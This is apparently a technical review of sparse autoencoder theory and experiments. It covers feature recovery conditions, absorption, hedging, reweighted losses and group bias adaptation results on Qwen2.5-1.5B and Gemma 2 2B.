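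The test doesn't cover feature hierarchies, groups of features that tend to appear together, or features whose amounts rise and fall together. ρ₂ is also a crude summary of such data because it reflects only the worst pair. It equals 1 whether a data set has one nested pair among a million unrelated features or consists entirely of nested pairs, though an autoencoder might recover nearly everything in the first case and much less in the second.

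### Can direction alone separate features?

Chen and colleagues' theorem requires both low co-occurrence and incoherence. Their statement that these conditions make features distinguishable "by occurrence pattern or direction" wrongly suggests that either would be enough.

An autoencoder can sometimes separate features by direction alone, even when they often occur together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature occurred in 34.5% of the data points and the rarest in 5%. Since 1/√50 is about 14%, these data are almost certainly well outside the condition. An autoencoder still learned the features exactly when its L0 was 11, the true average number of features per data point. This problem is easier than the one Chen and colleagues study, because there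 is no superposition, but the result shows that low co-occurrence isn't a general requirement for recovery.

Hierarchies are less clear-cut. Let "code" point along (1, 0) and "Python" along (0, 1). Suppose at first that the amounts are fixed, so that a token from any other language is (1, 0) and a Python token is (0.71, 0.71). At least three dictionaries reproduce both tokens:

| Directions | Other code, (1, 0) | Python, (0.71, 0.71) |
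|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 of the first | 0.71 of each |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 of the first | 1 of the second |
| (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 of each | 1 of the second |

The top row shows the true dictionary. Incoherence rules out the middle row, whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but not the bottom row, whose directions are perpendicular. The bottom row in effect has one feature for Python code and another for "not Python".

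Varying the amounts of "code" and "Python" would rule out the other perpendicular dictionaries. If some tokens contain a lot of "Python" and very little "code", such as (0.1, 0.99), the bottom dictionary needs a coefficient of −0.63, but coefficients in this model can't be negative. Once the amounts cover the whole range between the two axes, only the true dictionary remains. A parent feature can therefore be separated from its child by direction even when ρ₂ is 1, if the two are perpendicular and their amounts vary freely.

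However, training doesn't reward perpendicular latents. It rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which favours the middle row.

### Absorption

The middle row is an example of feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described the effect. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) illustrates it with a hypothetical latent that seems to stand for US cities but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, because a separate latent for each city fires instead.

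In the table, the true dictionary uses two latents for a Python token, with activations that add up to 1.41, while the absorbed dictionary uses one, with an activation of 1. Both reconstruct the token perfectly, so an L1 penalty favors absorption, as would a penalty on the number of active latents.

Absorption also shows a weakness in defining recovery by direction. In the middle row, "code" counts as recovered because a latent has exactly its direction, even though that latent does not activate on any Python token. "Python" does not count, because its cosine similarity with the closest latent is only 0.71.

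GBA has no sparsity penalty, but it can represent the same solution. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.8, the latent along (1, 0) fires only on non-Python code and the latent along (0.71, 0.71) fires only on Python. A target frequency below that of "code" could encourage this solution by stopping the "code" latent from firing on the tokens that match it least. GBA has a very low absorption score on Gemma 2 2B, though, so this may not happen often.

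Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that absorption or something like it is unavoidable in L1 dictionary learning, even with an ideal encoder. The proof starts from a condition that any two features in an optimal dictionary must meet. Suppose the two features are "Python" and "code", and let z be the activation of "Python", which is sometimes zero, and μ its mean. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two features' directions must lie between the smallest and largest values of (z − μ)/μ on tokens where "code" is off.

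If the two features are sparse and independent, z ranges from zero to several times its mean while "code" is off. The interval then runs from −1 to 1, and any angle is allowed. But if "Python" implies "code", z is always zero when "code" is off, and the interval shrinks to the point −1. The cosine similarity would then have to be 1, making the two features identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a parent and a child that fires only when the parent does.

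Under this condition, correlation alone does no harm as long as each feature still takes a wide range of values while the other is off. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations on the kind of text used in training. Code and French and German Wikipedia did produce violations, mostly pairs in which one latent fired only when the other did. So finding no hierarchies in an L1 autoencoder is not evidence that the language model has none. The result doesn't cover TopK or GBA, which have no L1 penalty.

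A hierarchy can also collapse the other way, with one latent for the whole family replacing the latents for its members. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too, and gives a formula for when it pays. Suppose k members of a family are active. Separate latents incur the sparsity penalty λ once per member. A shared latent incurs it only once but leaves an error of α² for each member, where α measures how much the members differ from the family direction. The shared latent is cheaper when

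λ > α² · k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.28 for ten, so a larger active group merges at a lower penalty.

### Hedging

Correlated features cause a different problem when the autoencoder has too few latents. If a feature has no latent of its own, the latent for a correlated feature can reduce the reconstruction error by including a little of the missing feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging.

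In one example, a single latent has to represent two perpendicular features of equal strength. The first occurs alone in 30% of data points and with the second in another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, the expected squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing second feature. Tilting the latent 17 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.07. Its cosine similarity with the first feature is then 0.96, which passes a recovery threshold of 0.9 but not one of 0.98.

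In related simulations, they changed how the two features depend on each other:

- With independent features, the latent learned the first feature cleanly.
- With a positive correlation, it mixed in some of the second feature, but a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this.
- With a negative correlation, it mixed in a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. It still had problems only when the features formed a strict hierarchy, which led to absorption.

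| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence required | One feature implies another | Any correlation |
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction loss |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Worse when the autoencoder is | Wider | Narrower |

Nobody knows which latents are missing for a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new ones then took over, the old latents should change along the new latents' directions. The old latents did change more along those directions than along random ones. On Gemma, the effect was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but some of it remained at 65,536. Hedging would produce this result, but the result doesn't establish that the new latents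 represent true features.

Even a wide autoencoder can mix features if it lets too few latents fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per input (L0) over a batch instead of the number on each input. They used five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of the data points, and correlated the first with the other four. With the correct L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five. When they started an autoencoder at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first.

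In the data with 50 features, training with an L0 of 5 instead of 11 distorted every latent. The distorted autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so training would move away from it even if it started there.

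Negative correlations may cause more trouble than positive ones in language, because most pairs of specific topics do not occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could pick up a meaningless negative "Harry Potter" component.

The effect of a low L0 is also hard to undo. In one experiment, the autoencoder learned the right features when L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to the correct 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it was raised from 2 to 11. GBA's firing rates also start high and fall, which may protect it from this failure as long as its targets don't end up too low.

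### Recovery under weaker conditions

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a recovery theorem with a much weaker limit on co-occurrence. For any two features, the first must occur without the second in at least some fixed share of its occurrences. If that share is 10%, ρ₂ can be as high as 0.9, for any number of features.

The theorem also covers autoencoders with fewer latents than there are features. In this case, a near-optimal dictionary recovers the most common features first, where "near-optimal" means that its reconstruction error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible for its size and sparsity. Let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all features except the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary of size m contains every feature whose frequency is at least C · T(m), where the constant C doesn't depend on m or on the number of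 features.

However, the theorem covers only dictionaries that are already near-optimal. Unlike Chen and colleagues' theorem, it doesn't address whether any training procedure finds one. It also requires that the sparsity is right, that the amounts vary over their whole range, and that no small group of learned directions is close to linearly dependent.

The guarantee can be weak for language. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of size m recovers about √m features, up to a constant factor. For a dictionary of size 10,000, that is on the order of 100 features. Under Zipf's law, where the frequency is proportional to 1/i, the guaranteed number doesn't grow with m until m is close to the total number of features. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

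A second theorem covers hierarchies, which break even this weaker condition. Each family has a parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. For sufficiently common families, a near-optimal dictionary has latents that fire on nearly the right inputs for the parent and for both children. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee the directions. For any λ ≥ 0,

h₁ · code + h₂ · Python = (h₁ + λh₂) · code + h₂ · (Python − λ · code).

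Both sides use the same features on the same tokens, with nonnegative coefficients. With λ = 1 and perpendicular features, the alternative direction for "Python" has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true one. An autoencoder that learned it would not meet Chen and colleagues' definition of recovery, even though its latents would fire on exactly the right tokens. Assuming incoherence would rule out this alternative, but Peng and colleagues don't assume incoherence in that form.

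The theory was tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The tests used TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents and searched for latents that matched the levels of three known hierarchies: letter prefixes, places and species. At every level, the two widest autoencoders had the best matches on average.

Absorption can appear and then recede as autoencoders get wider, as happened with the prefix "a". In an autoencoder for Google's gemini-embedding-2 with 512 latents, the latent for "a" fired on 96% of the inputs with the prefix "ab" and 99% of those with "as". With 2,048 latents, the latent for "a" fired on only 24% and 39% of them, because separate latents for "ab" and "as" fired instead on most of these inputs. At much larger widths, the match between the latent and the prefix "a" improved again.

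Peng and colleagues raised K, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128 as the autoencoders grew. The temporary decline disappeared when they gave the smaller autoencoders the same K as the largest. Too few active latents may therefore cause much of what looks like an effect of width, which qualifies the rule that absorption gets worse with width. This evidence is about when latents fire, so it supports the second theorem but does not show that the autoencoders recovered the true directions.

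Synthetic data can test both. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates features with adjustable correlations and arranges some of them in trees, where a child can occur only if its parent does. Its standard data set has 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes separate scores for how well latents match the features' directions and how well they match the features' occurrences. An absorbed parent could score well on directions and badly on occurrences, while the alternative "Python" direction would do the reverse. Chen and colleagues' synthetic experiments include no such trees, so they don't show how GBA would do on either score.

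## When does the ordinary training objective miss the true features, and does reweighting help?

We can learn little about the usual reconstruction loss from Chen and colleagues' recovery theorem, because the output of its autoencoder stays close to zero. Cui and colleagues work out where the minimum of that loss lies. In the cases they solve, the latents at the minimum have the same directions as the true features, but their activations can be wrong when several features occur in the same token. To correct this, they propose reweighting the loss. Reweighting raised interpretability scores in their tests, but their theory doesn't establish that it improves recovery.

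### The model and the definition of recovery

As before, each activation vector x is a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by a nonnegative amount hᵢ, with more features than dimensions. Here the amounts are also independent and identically distributed. Each is zero with probability S, so every feature has frequency 1 − S and a token contains n(1 − S) features on average. Cui and colleagues take the directions from a small network like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which learns to compress the amounts into d numbers and rebuild them.

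The autoencoder has tied weights and no biases, so the activation of latent m is z_m = φ(w_m·x). Training minimises only the reconstruction loss, with no sparsity penalty.

Under full recovery, the latents match the true feature amounts except that their order may differ and any extra latents are zero. For example, with three features and five latents, the amounts (0.5, 0, 1.0) could appear as (1.0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0).

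### Shrinking and vanishing

The closed-form solution is w_i = v_i for every feature, with weights of zero for any spare latents. In the ICLR version, Cui and colleagues derive it for features that form "digons" (pairs of opposite directions) or "polygons". In their proof, each group of p features has pairwise cosine similarities of −1/(p − 1), and different groups are perpendicular. This covers pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, but not the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, in which neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.31.

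The smallest case is one digon in one dimension, with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1. The activation vector is the single number h₁ − h₂, and the two latents compute its positive and negative parts:

| True amounts | Activation vector | Latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | (1.0, 0) |
| (1.0, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, but in the middle row the first feature has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.6 and the second has vanished. In the last row both have vanished. An L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, but this happens without any penalty, because the features partly cancel before they reach the autoencoder.

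Cui and colleagues point out that shrinking can also change which latent is most active. Suppose a third feature, with its own dimension, is added to the middle row in an amount of 0.7. Its latent has an activation of 0.7, which makes it the most active, although the first feature is more prominent.

The failure in this example is hard to attribute to the training objective. The amounts (1.0, 0.4) and (0.6, 0) produce the same activation vector, so no method could tell them apart without further assumptions.

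A fairer test uses three features, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, with at most two features in each token. The activation vector now determines the amounts, because each direction in the plane lies between one particular pair of features. But even when the latents point exactly along the features, the encoder gets the amounts wrong. It turns (1.0, 0.8, 0) into (0.6, 0.3, 0), and (1.0, 0.4, 0) into (0.8, 0, 0).

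The triangle also shows an error in the closed-form result. A token that contains two features in equal amounts gets a reconstruction only half as long as x, so longer weight vectors would fit it better. If each amount is 0 or 1 with equal probability, making every weight vector about 10% longer lowers the expected loss by 20%, so the stated solution isn't the minimum. The proof wrongly assumes that the gradient is zero whenever the average reconstruction error is zero. The gradient weights each error by how strongly the latents fire, so errors that average to zero can still produce a nonzero gradient.

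This correction changes the lengths of the weight vectors but not their directions. Chen and colleagues define recovery only in terms of direction, so by their definition the latents would still have recovered all three features.

The directions can also be wrong if the activation function is TopK and K is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for the same kind of autoencoder, with tied weights and no biases, and for features that are exactly perpendicular, so interference is not the cause.

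### Why recovery returns as S approaches 1

If a token contains only feature i, the latent for that feature has the activation hᵢ, and the latent for feature j has hᵢ times their cosine similarity. When that similarity is zero or negative, ReLU sets the second activation to zero and recovery is exact. The probability that a token with at least one feature has exactly one is

nSⁿ⁻¹(1 − S) / (1 − Sⁿ),

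which tends to 1 as S does. For 1,000 features, it gives:

| S | Average features per token | Tokens with no features | Share of the rest with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

So "extremely sparse" means that most tokens have no active features, which is hard to imagine in a language model.

At any S below 1, these latents can't recover the amounts exactly, because with more features than dimensions, at least two features aren't perpendicular, and independent features sometimes occur together. The conclusion that sparse autoencoders "generally fail" therefore depends partly on a strict definition of failure, which treats an activation that is wrong by 1% the same as one that vanishes.

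The requirement that no two features have a positive cosine similarity also limits the theorem for ReLU. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet it, or 3,072 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the features must also be nearly perpendicular, very little superposition is possible. For example, if no cosine similarity is below −0.1, the features can outnumber the dimensions by at most 10%.

Other activation functions avoid this limit. JumpReLU can have a threshold above the interference, and TopK with K = 1 keeps only the correct latent when a token contains one feature. Cui and colleagues claim the same for larger K, but this is wrong when features have positive similarities, as in the earlier example, where K = 2 kept a latent whose feature was absent.

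Cui and colleagues prove that the correct solution is unique as S approaches 1, but only if the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features. With more latents, an incorrect solution can have the same loss as the correct one. For example, if the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), three latents of length 1 at angles of 45, −45 and 135 degrees reconstruct every token perfectly, even tokens that contain both features, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature. An L1 penalty would favour the correct latents, because on a token that contains one feature in an amount of 1, the rotated latents' activations add up to 1.41, while the correct latent's activation is only 1.

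### How the argument changed between versions

In June 2025, Cui and colleagues announced that extreme sparsity, a sparse activation function and at least n latents were together necessary and sufficient for recovering the true features. They argued for necessity with counterexamples, which can show that recovery sometimes fails without a condition, but not that it always fails.

The counterexample for sparsity contains a mistake. It uses the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a token with amounts (1, 1, 0), and gives the latent activations as (1, 0, 0). With ReLU they are (1, 1, 0), which is full recovery. The amounts (0, 1, 1) would have worked, because the second and third features cancel and neither is recovered.

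The ICLR version by Cui and colleagues opens with a closed-form solution, which is a better argument because it shows how recovery fails. They keep the theorems for S near 1 and add experiments on a larger language model and on how sensitive their method is to its settings.

### The reweighted loss

Cui and colleagues' remedy starts from the difference between the loss they can measure and the one they would like to minimise. Let eᵢ = hᵢ − zᵢ be the error in the amount of feature i. If the latents point along unit-length features, then

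‖x − x̂‖² = Σ eᵢ² + Σ eᵢeⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The left side is the reconstruction loss. The first sum on the right is the error in the amounts, which nobody can compute for a language model, and the second is the gap between the two. In the digon example with amounts (1.0, 0.4), both errors are 0.4. The first sum is 0.32 and the second is −0.32, so the reconstruction loss is zero. Two further gap terms appear when the latents don't point along the features.

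The reweighted autoencoder, WSAE, gives a weight γₖ to each coordinate of the activation vector and minimises

Σ γₖ²(xₖ − x̂ₖ)².

The weights apply to the d input coordinates, not to latents or tokens. In the gap, the weighted sum Σ γₖ²vᵢₖvⱼₖ replaces the dot product vᵢ·vⱼ. The rule keeps weights near 1 for coordinates that mostly carry one feature and lowers them for coordinates that mix several, so interference in the mixed coordinates counts for less.

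Cui and colleagues illustrate the rule with the three features just mentioned. The first coordinate carries feature 1 alone and the second carries h₂ − h₃, so the second should get a smaller weight. If γ₂² is 0.5, the interference between features 2 and 3 weakens from −1 to −0.5.

But reweighting doesn't improve recovery here. The ordinary autoencoder already reconstructs both coordinates perfectly, so its loss is zero with any weights, and the same latents remain optimal. They still turn the amounts (0, 1.0, 0.4) into (0, 0.6, 0). The gap also stays at −0.32, because the smaller weight reduces each feature's weighted length along with the interference.

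Cui and colleagues prove the formula for the gap. They argue that smaller interference terms should bring the two losses closer together, but they don't prove that the new minimum has a smaller error in the amounts. The gap disappears for every possible error only if the matrix of weighted dot products is the identity. This is impossible under superposition, because the matrix has n rows but a rank of at most d.

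Reweighting can still matter because, in practice, the autoencoder can never reconstruct everything, and the weights determine which errors training reduces first. This could help if some coordinates are close to monosemantic. If the features were random directions, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem, every coordinate would mix all of them to a similar degree, and the rule would give no reason to favor one coordinate over another.

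### What the experiments measured

Cui and colleagues tested the conditions for recovery on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions. They passed in one feature at a time and counted how many features activated each latent on average. This number fell as S increased, as the autoencoder grew from 20 latents to 200, and when they used JumpReLU or TopK with K = 2 instead of no activation function.

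These trends agree with the theory but don't test its main claim, because shrinking and vanishing require at least two features in a token and the test inputs contain only one. The data are also outside the scope of the theorem for ReLU, since with 200 features in 20 dimensions, many pairs must have positive cosine similarities.

Nobody knows which coordinates are monosemantic in a language model, so Cui and colleagues use variance as a proxy, citing earlier work that links high variance to monosemanticity. They set γₖ to the variance of coordinate k raised to a power α. With α = 1, a coordinate with ten times the variance of another has its squared error weighted 100 times as heavily. High-variance coordinates usually dominate the ordinary loss already, and this reweighting increases their influence.

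Cui and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with K = 32 on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, with 32 latents for every input dimension. With α = 1, the average interpretability score rose from 76.1% to 79.8%, and the gains ranged from 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points. With α = 0.5, the average gain was 1.4 points, and two layers scored slightly lower than with the ordinary loss. In a faster variant of TopK, which picks the most active latent in each of K groups, reweighting added 1.9 to 2.7 points on the last three layers. They also report improvements on Llama-3-8B.

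This is reasonable evidence that reweighting makes latents easier to describe, at least on Pythia, but it doesn't show that they are closer to the true features. The scoring method in the appendix also skips latents whose activations vary in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, so the scores are weak evidence about rare features.

The vision experiment used ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, trained with a method that gives it some monosemantic coordinates. The experiment used this method because the coordinates of ordinary contrastive models are often too mixed to tell apart, which suggests that the weighting rule has little basis for setting weights in such models. The autoencoder had 16,384 latents and K = 16. The experiment measured semantic consistency, the fraction of a latent's top-activating images that belong to the most common class among them.

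Reweighting improved semantic consistency over a wide range of α, but the weights in the main experiment came from the semantic consistency of the input coordinates. The method therefore used class labels to improve a score based on class labels. Reweighting also improved the score in a later test that used variance as the weight, which avoids this problem and makes the result more convincing.

### A minimum and a training path

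| | Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they analyse | The minimum of the reconstruction loss | A few large gradient steps from random weights |
| Meaning of recovery | Activations equal the true amounts | Some latent points along each feature |
| Meaning of "sparse" | S near 1, so almost no token has two features | A fixed number of features per token, at least 3 |
| Feature directions | At least 90 degrees apart, for ReLU | Random, so nearly perpendicular |
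| Number of latents | At least n, or exactly n for uniqueness | At least about n³ |
| Biases | None | One fixed negative value |

The two papers are consistent with each other, and their positive results apply to different data. Cui and colleagues guarantee recovery when tokens almost never contain more than one feature, while Chen and colleagues' conditions require every token to contain at least three.

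Cui and colleagues establish where some minima lie but not whether gradient descent reaches them. Chen and colleagues follow gradient steps, but these don't end near a minimum of the reconstruction loss. Neither result covers a full run from random weights to a good reconstruction. This gap matters in practice because *Sparse but Wrong* and other experiments found autoencoders that reached low loss with the wrong features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also reports that autoencoders failed to recover synthetic features in which child features imply their parents. It presents this failure as a measure of how far trained autoencoders fall short of what is recoverable in principle.

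Both theories assume that features are independent or nearly so, which excludes hierarchies. Cui and colleagues suggest an extension to cases like their "blue" example. Under this extension, features that don't overlap are easier to recover than general features that do, which they offer as a partial explanation of absorption.

### Later objectives with guarantees

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), two of them from Cui's group, give a more general analysis in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They allow separate encoder and decoder weights and cover related methods that predict one layer's activations from another's. They approximate the loss by considering one feature per token, and show that it can be zero even when no latent matches a true feature. The approximation error is at most the largest possible squared reconstruction error times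 the square of the average number of features per token. This bound is useful only if that average is far below 1, so the theory again concerns extremely sparse data.

They also prove that training can reach partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. In their example, one latent responds equally to two perpendicular features, and a second latent is dead. The loss is 1 when it could be 0. The first latent can shift to representing only one of the features without the loss rising at any point, but the loss would still be 1 afterward. The dead latent is therefore the real obstacle, which fits their finding that resetting dead latents lowered the loss on Llama 3.1 8B.

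The proposed remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows. It comes with no theorem that the remaining features will be recovered. The experiment used 1,000 synthetic features in 768 dimensions, with about ten per token, much denser than the accompanying theory allows. Among the features that were not anchored, the share recovered at a cosine similarity of 0.95 rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none with or without anchoring. The gains are modest, and anyone applying the method to a language model would first have to find true features to use as anchors.

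Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, modify the L1 penalty instead. When dictionary directions are very similar, a small change in the input can change the best sparse code abruptly, and they argue that a one-layer encoder can't reproduce these jumps, so latents die. Their objective adds a penalty on the squared activations, with strength λ₂, and makes the L1 penalty heavier for latents that have been less active on average. They prove that, for a fixed dictionary and fixed penalties, the best code changes by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the change in the input. This factor is about 35 at their setting of λ₂ = 0.0001, so the bound still allows a change of 0.01 in an input of length 1 to change the code by about 0.35.

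A second theorem states that the method identifies which latents correspond to true features. It assumes that the dictionary is fixed, that every true feature has an average activation above some minimum, and that the running averages converge to the correct values. It also assumes that the L1 penalty disappears for true features and grows without limit for false ones. These assumptions already contain much of the conclusion, because the correct average is zero for every false latent and above the minimum for every true feature.

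Even then, the theorem doesn't recover how much of each feature a token contains. Once the L1 penalty on the true features has disappeared, the squared penalty is lower when activation is spread over several latents. With the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a token that contains only the third, in an amount of 1, gets a code close to (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) instead of (0, 0, 1).

Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments support the narrower claim that the method keeps more latents alive. On Llama 3.1 8B with an L0 of about 128, it left 39% of latents dead, compared with 80% for TopK. But the TopK baseline lacked the auxiliary loss that researchers often add to prevent dead latents, and it still explained more of the variance (66% against 47%).

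Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders trained separately on the same data have nearly the same dictionaries and activations, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct almost every input with a small error. The disagreement tends to zero as the error does. The theorem also requires the latents that fire on any two inputs to be close to perpendicular as a group, and their activations to vary enough. For every latent, some pairs of inputs must share that latent and no other. This last condition rules out strict hierarchies, since any two inputs that activate "Python" would also both activate "code".

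Their modified autoencoder, iSAE, allows negative activations and penalises latents that are far from perpendicular. A further version refines its latent activations over five steps instead of computing them in one. On synthetic data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, that version reached an error of 0.001, and two runs activated almost the same latents (99.7% overlap). On Pythia-160M, its error was 0.148, too large for the theorem to guarantee close agreement, and the overlap was 37.5%, slightly below that of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The five-step version reconstructed Pythia's activations better than any other they tested, so they attribute the remaining instability to difficult optimisation rather than an overly simple encoder.

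## What do the language-model experiments with group bias adaptation show?

Nobody can check directly whether GBA finds a language model's true features, so Chen and colleagues compared it with other training methods on properties they could measure. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it balanced reconstruction against sparsity about as well as TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, it explained more variance than six other kinds of autoencoder and had the lowest absorption score. But two training runs on Qwen agreed closely on only about 240 of 66,000 latents. GBA also lost several of its advantages on Gemma when L0 was low.

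### The two set-ups

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | MLP outputs at layers 2, 13 and 26 | Residual stream after layer 12 |
| Dimensions | 1,536 | 2,304 |
| Latents | About 66,000 | About 66,000 |
| Number of groups | 3, 10 or 20 | 20 |
| Highest target | 5% to 50% | 50% |
| Rivals | L1, TopK and BA | Six autoencoders from the benchmark SAEBench |
| Who trained the rivals | Chen and colleagues | The benchmark's creators |

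The Qwen autoencoders reconstruct the output of one MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The Gemma autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, as it stands at layer 12.

For Qwen, Chen and colleagues used GitHub code and English Wikipedia articles from the Pile, a public text collection. They cut each document after 1,024 tokens and trained on one source at a time, using 99,800 documents, or about 100 million tokens. They kept another 200 documents for validation.

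These experiments test GBA as a practical method, not the recovery theorem. None of them estimates how many features the language model has, how many a token contains, how often each one occurs or how often two occur together. The Qwen autoencoders also used JumpReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. Good results on Qwen therefore don't show that the theorem applies to language models, and bad results wouldn't have refuted it.

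### Reconstruction and sparsity on Qwen

Reconstruction error means little without the sparsity, so Chen and colleagues plotted one against the other. They traced a curve for each competing method by varying K from 50 to 600 for TopK, the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 for L1, and the single target from 0.3% to 10% for BA.

GBA's results were close to the TopK curve, the best of the three. GBA had clearly lower error than L1 and BA at the same sparsity. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report this pattern for GitHub text at all three layers and for Wikipedia text at layer 26.

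The paper also reports that GBA beats TopK if TopK's sparsity is measured by its pre-activations. This comparison is unfair to TopK because it counts every latent with a positive pre-activation, including those that TopK then sets to zero, which have no effect on the reconstruction.

However, the TopK baseline was basic. Like Chaudhry and colleagues' baseline, it lacked the auxiliary loss used to reduce dead latents, so the tie doesn't establish that GBA would match a well-tuned TopK autoencoder.

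The comparison with BA is more informative because BA is GBA with one group. It supports the claim that a range of target firing rates works better on real text than a single target. Chen and colleagues favor the explanation that each group learned features of matching frequency, but the curves don't show what each group learned. The result is also slightly awkward for the theory, because the theorem covers a single group, and on Qwen the single-group version did worse than TopK, which has no recovery theorem in either version of the paper.

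### How much the settings matter

Chen and colleagues tested GBA's settings on layer 26 with GitHub text. They tried 3, 10 and 20 groups, highest targets of 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and lowest targets of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5%, which makes 36 combinations.

When the highest target was 5%, the reconstruction error was larger, probably because latents for common features couldn't fire often enough. As the highest target rose, the results for different settings moved closer together and closer to the TopK curve. At 50%, neither the lowest target nor the number of groups made much difference if there were at least ten groups.

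The average target helps explain why ten groups are enough. With targets from 50% to 0.1%, it is:

| Groups | Average target |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 8.9% |

With three groups, a third of all latents may fire on up to half of all tokens. In the experiments, this gave denser activations and a lower error. The average target firing frequency drops by more than seven percentage points from three groups to ten, but by only about one from ten to twenty.

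The Qwen results are good evidence that the reconstruction trade-off doesn't depend on careful tuning, at least for the layer and text tested. They are weaker evidence that feature recovery doesn't depend on it. In the synthetic test with 128 features, setting the highest target activation frequency too low ruined recovery. On Qwen, the only visible effect of the corresponding mistake is a somewhat larger reconstruction error, and nobody knows how many features the autoencoder missed.

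The same stability makes GBA's sparsity hard to control. In the sparsest of these runs, an average token activated 132 of the 66,000 latents (about 0.2%), compared with 50 in the sparsest TopK runs.

### Agreement between training runs

If an autoencoder finds real features, it should find them again when training starts from different random weights. Chen and colleagues trained six GBA and six TopK autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds. For each latent in one run, they found the most similar latent in another run and counted the pair as a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.9. They averaged the results over all 15 pairs of runs for each method.

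They also repeated the count for the latents with the highest maximum activation, meaning the largest pre-activation on any validation token. With 66,000 latents, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Latents considered | GBA, share | TopK, share | GBA, count | TopK, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.66% | 3.17% | 242 | 209 |
| Top 25% | 1.46% | 1.27% | 241 | 210 |
| Top 50% | 0.73% | 0.63% | 241 | 208 |
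| All | 0.37% | 0.32% | 244 | 211 |

The counts hardly change from row to row, so nearly all the matching latents are in the top tenth. The percentages fall only because the same 240 or so matches are divided by a larger number. GBA's lead over TopK in all four rows, which Chen and colleagues stress, is therefore really one result.

The difference of about 30 latents is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation across pairs of runs in the top row is about 7 latents for GBA and 4 for TopK. The matches themselves aren't due to chance either, because in 1,536 dimensions the best match for a random direction among 66,000 others typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.12. But GBA's advantage is small. It matches about 15% more latents than TopK, and with either method more than 99.6% of the latents have no close match in another run.

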